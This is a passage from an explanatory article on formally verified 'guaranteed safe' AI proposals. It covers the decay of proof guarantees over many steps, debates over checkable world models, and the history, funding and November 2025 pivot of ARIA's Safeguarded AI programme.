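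Dalrymple and colleagues also want guarantees to take doubts about the model into account. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step. A proof that covers n steps then holds in reality with a probability of at least

> (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, this is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. Supporters therefore propose guarantees for short periods, after which the system must pass a new check or shut down. Short periods make verification easier, and supporters cite Black-Box Simplex, which verifies only that the system can still recover. But a hundred periods of ten steps carry the same total risk as a thousand steps, unless new observations reveal the model's errors in time. It is also unclear how anyone would obtain a value for ε without knowing what the model leaves out.

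They also argue that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, which requires the world to be predictable enough to model. This shows at most that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside the AI system. A verifier needs a model that people can check, and the same paper admits that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when the model has to cover human behaviour.

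The defenders' strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can then check them, as they do for the cart's brakes. But writing down an assumption does not make it true, so the critics are right that justifying the model is most of the work. The two sides disagree partly about whether AI tools will soon make that work much easier, as the defenders expect.

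### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt described here to implement the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple set up at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) puts its budget at £59 million and reports that nine teams were to develop safety guarantees for practical uses. One team planned to use probabilistic models to verify AI systems that manage business processes. Another wanted to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid, using a learning method that grid operators had not adopted because it lacked safety guarantees.

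Until November 2025, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme planned to invest in specialised AI systems that would use its mathematical tools. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI systems had improved so quickly that it made more sense to extend the tools themselves, so that the next generation of AI could build on them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the new aim as a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance, with its value to be demonstrated in cybersecurity.

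Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, has succeeded Dalrymple as director. Dalrymple remains as technical advisor. The contracts and funding of the teams building the toolkit are unchanged. In version 2.0 of the programme's thesis, Ammann contrasts the new direction with the original plan from early 2024, which was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. ARIA also reviews new proposals in quarterly batches but expects to fund only a few.

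Cybersecurity avoids part of the modelling problem, because a program's behaviour is easier to describe exactly than that of a patient or a power grid. A model must still account for human attackers and physical hardware.

Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that by January 2026 Dalrymple himself had come to doubt that the science needed to make advanced AI systems reliable would arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He thinks the next best option is to control and limit the damage these systems can do.
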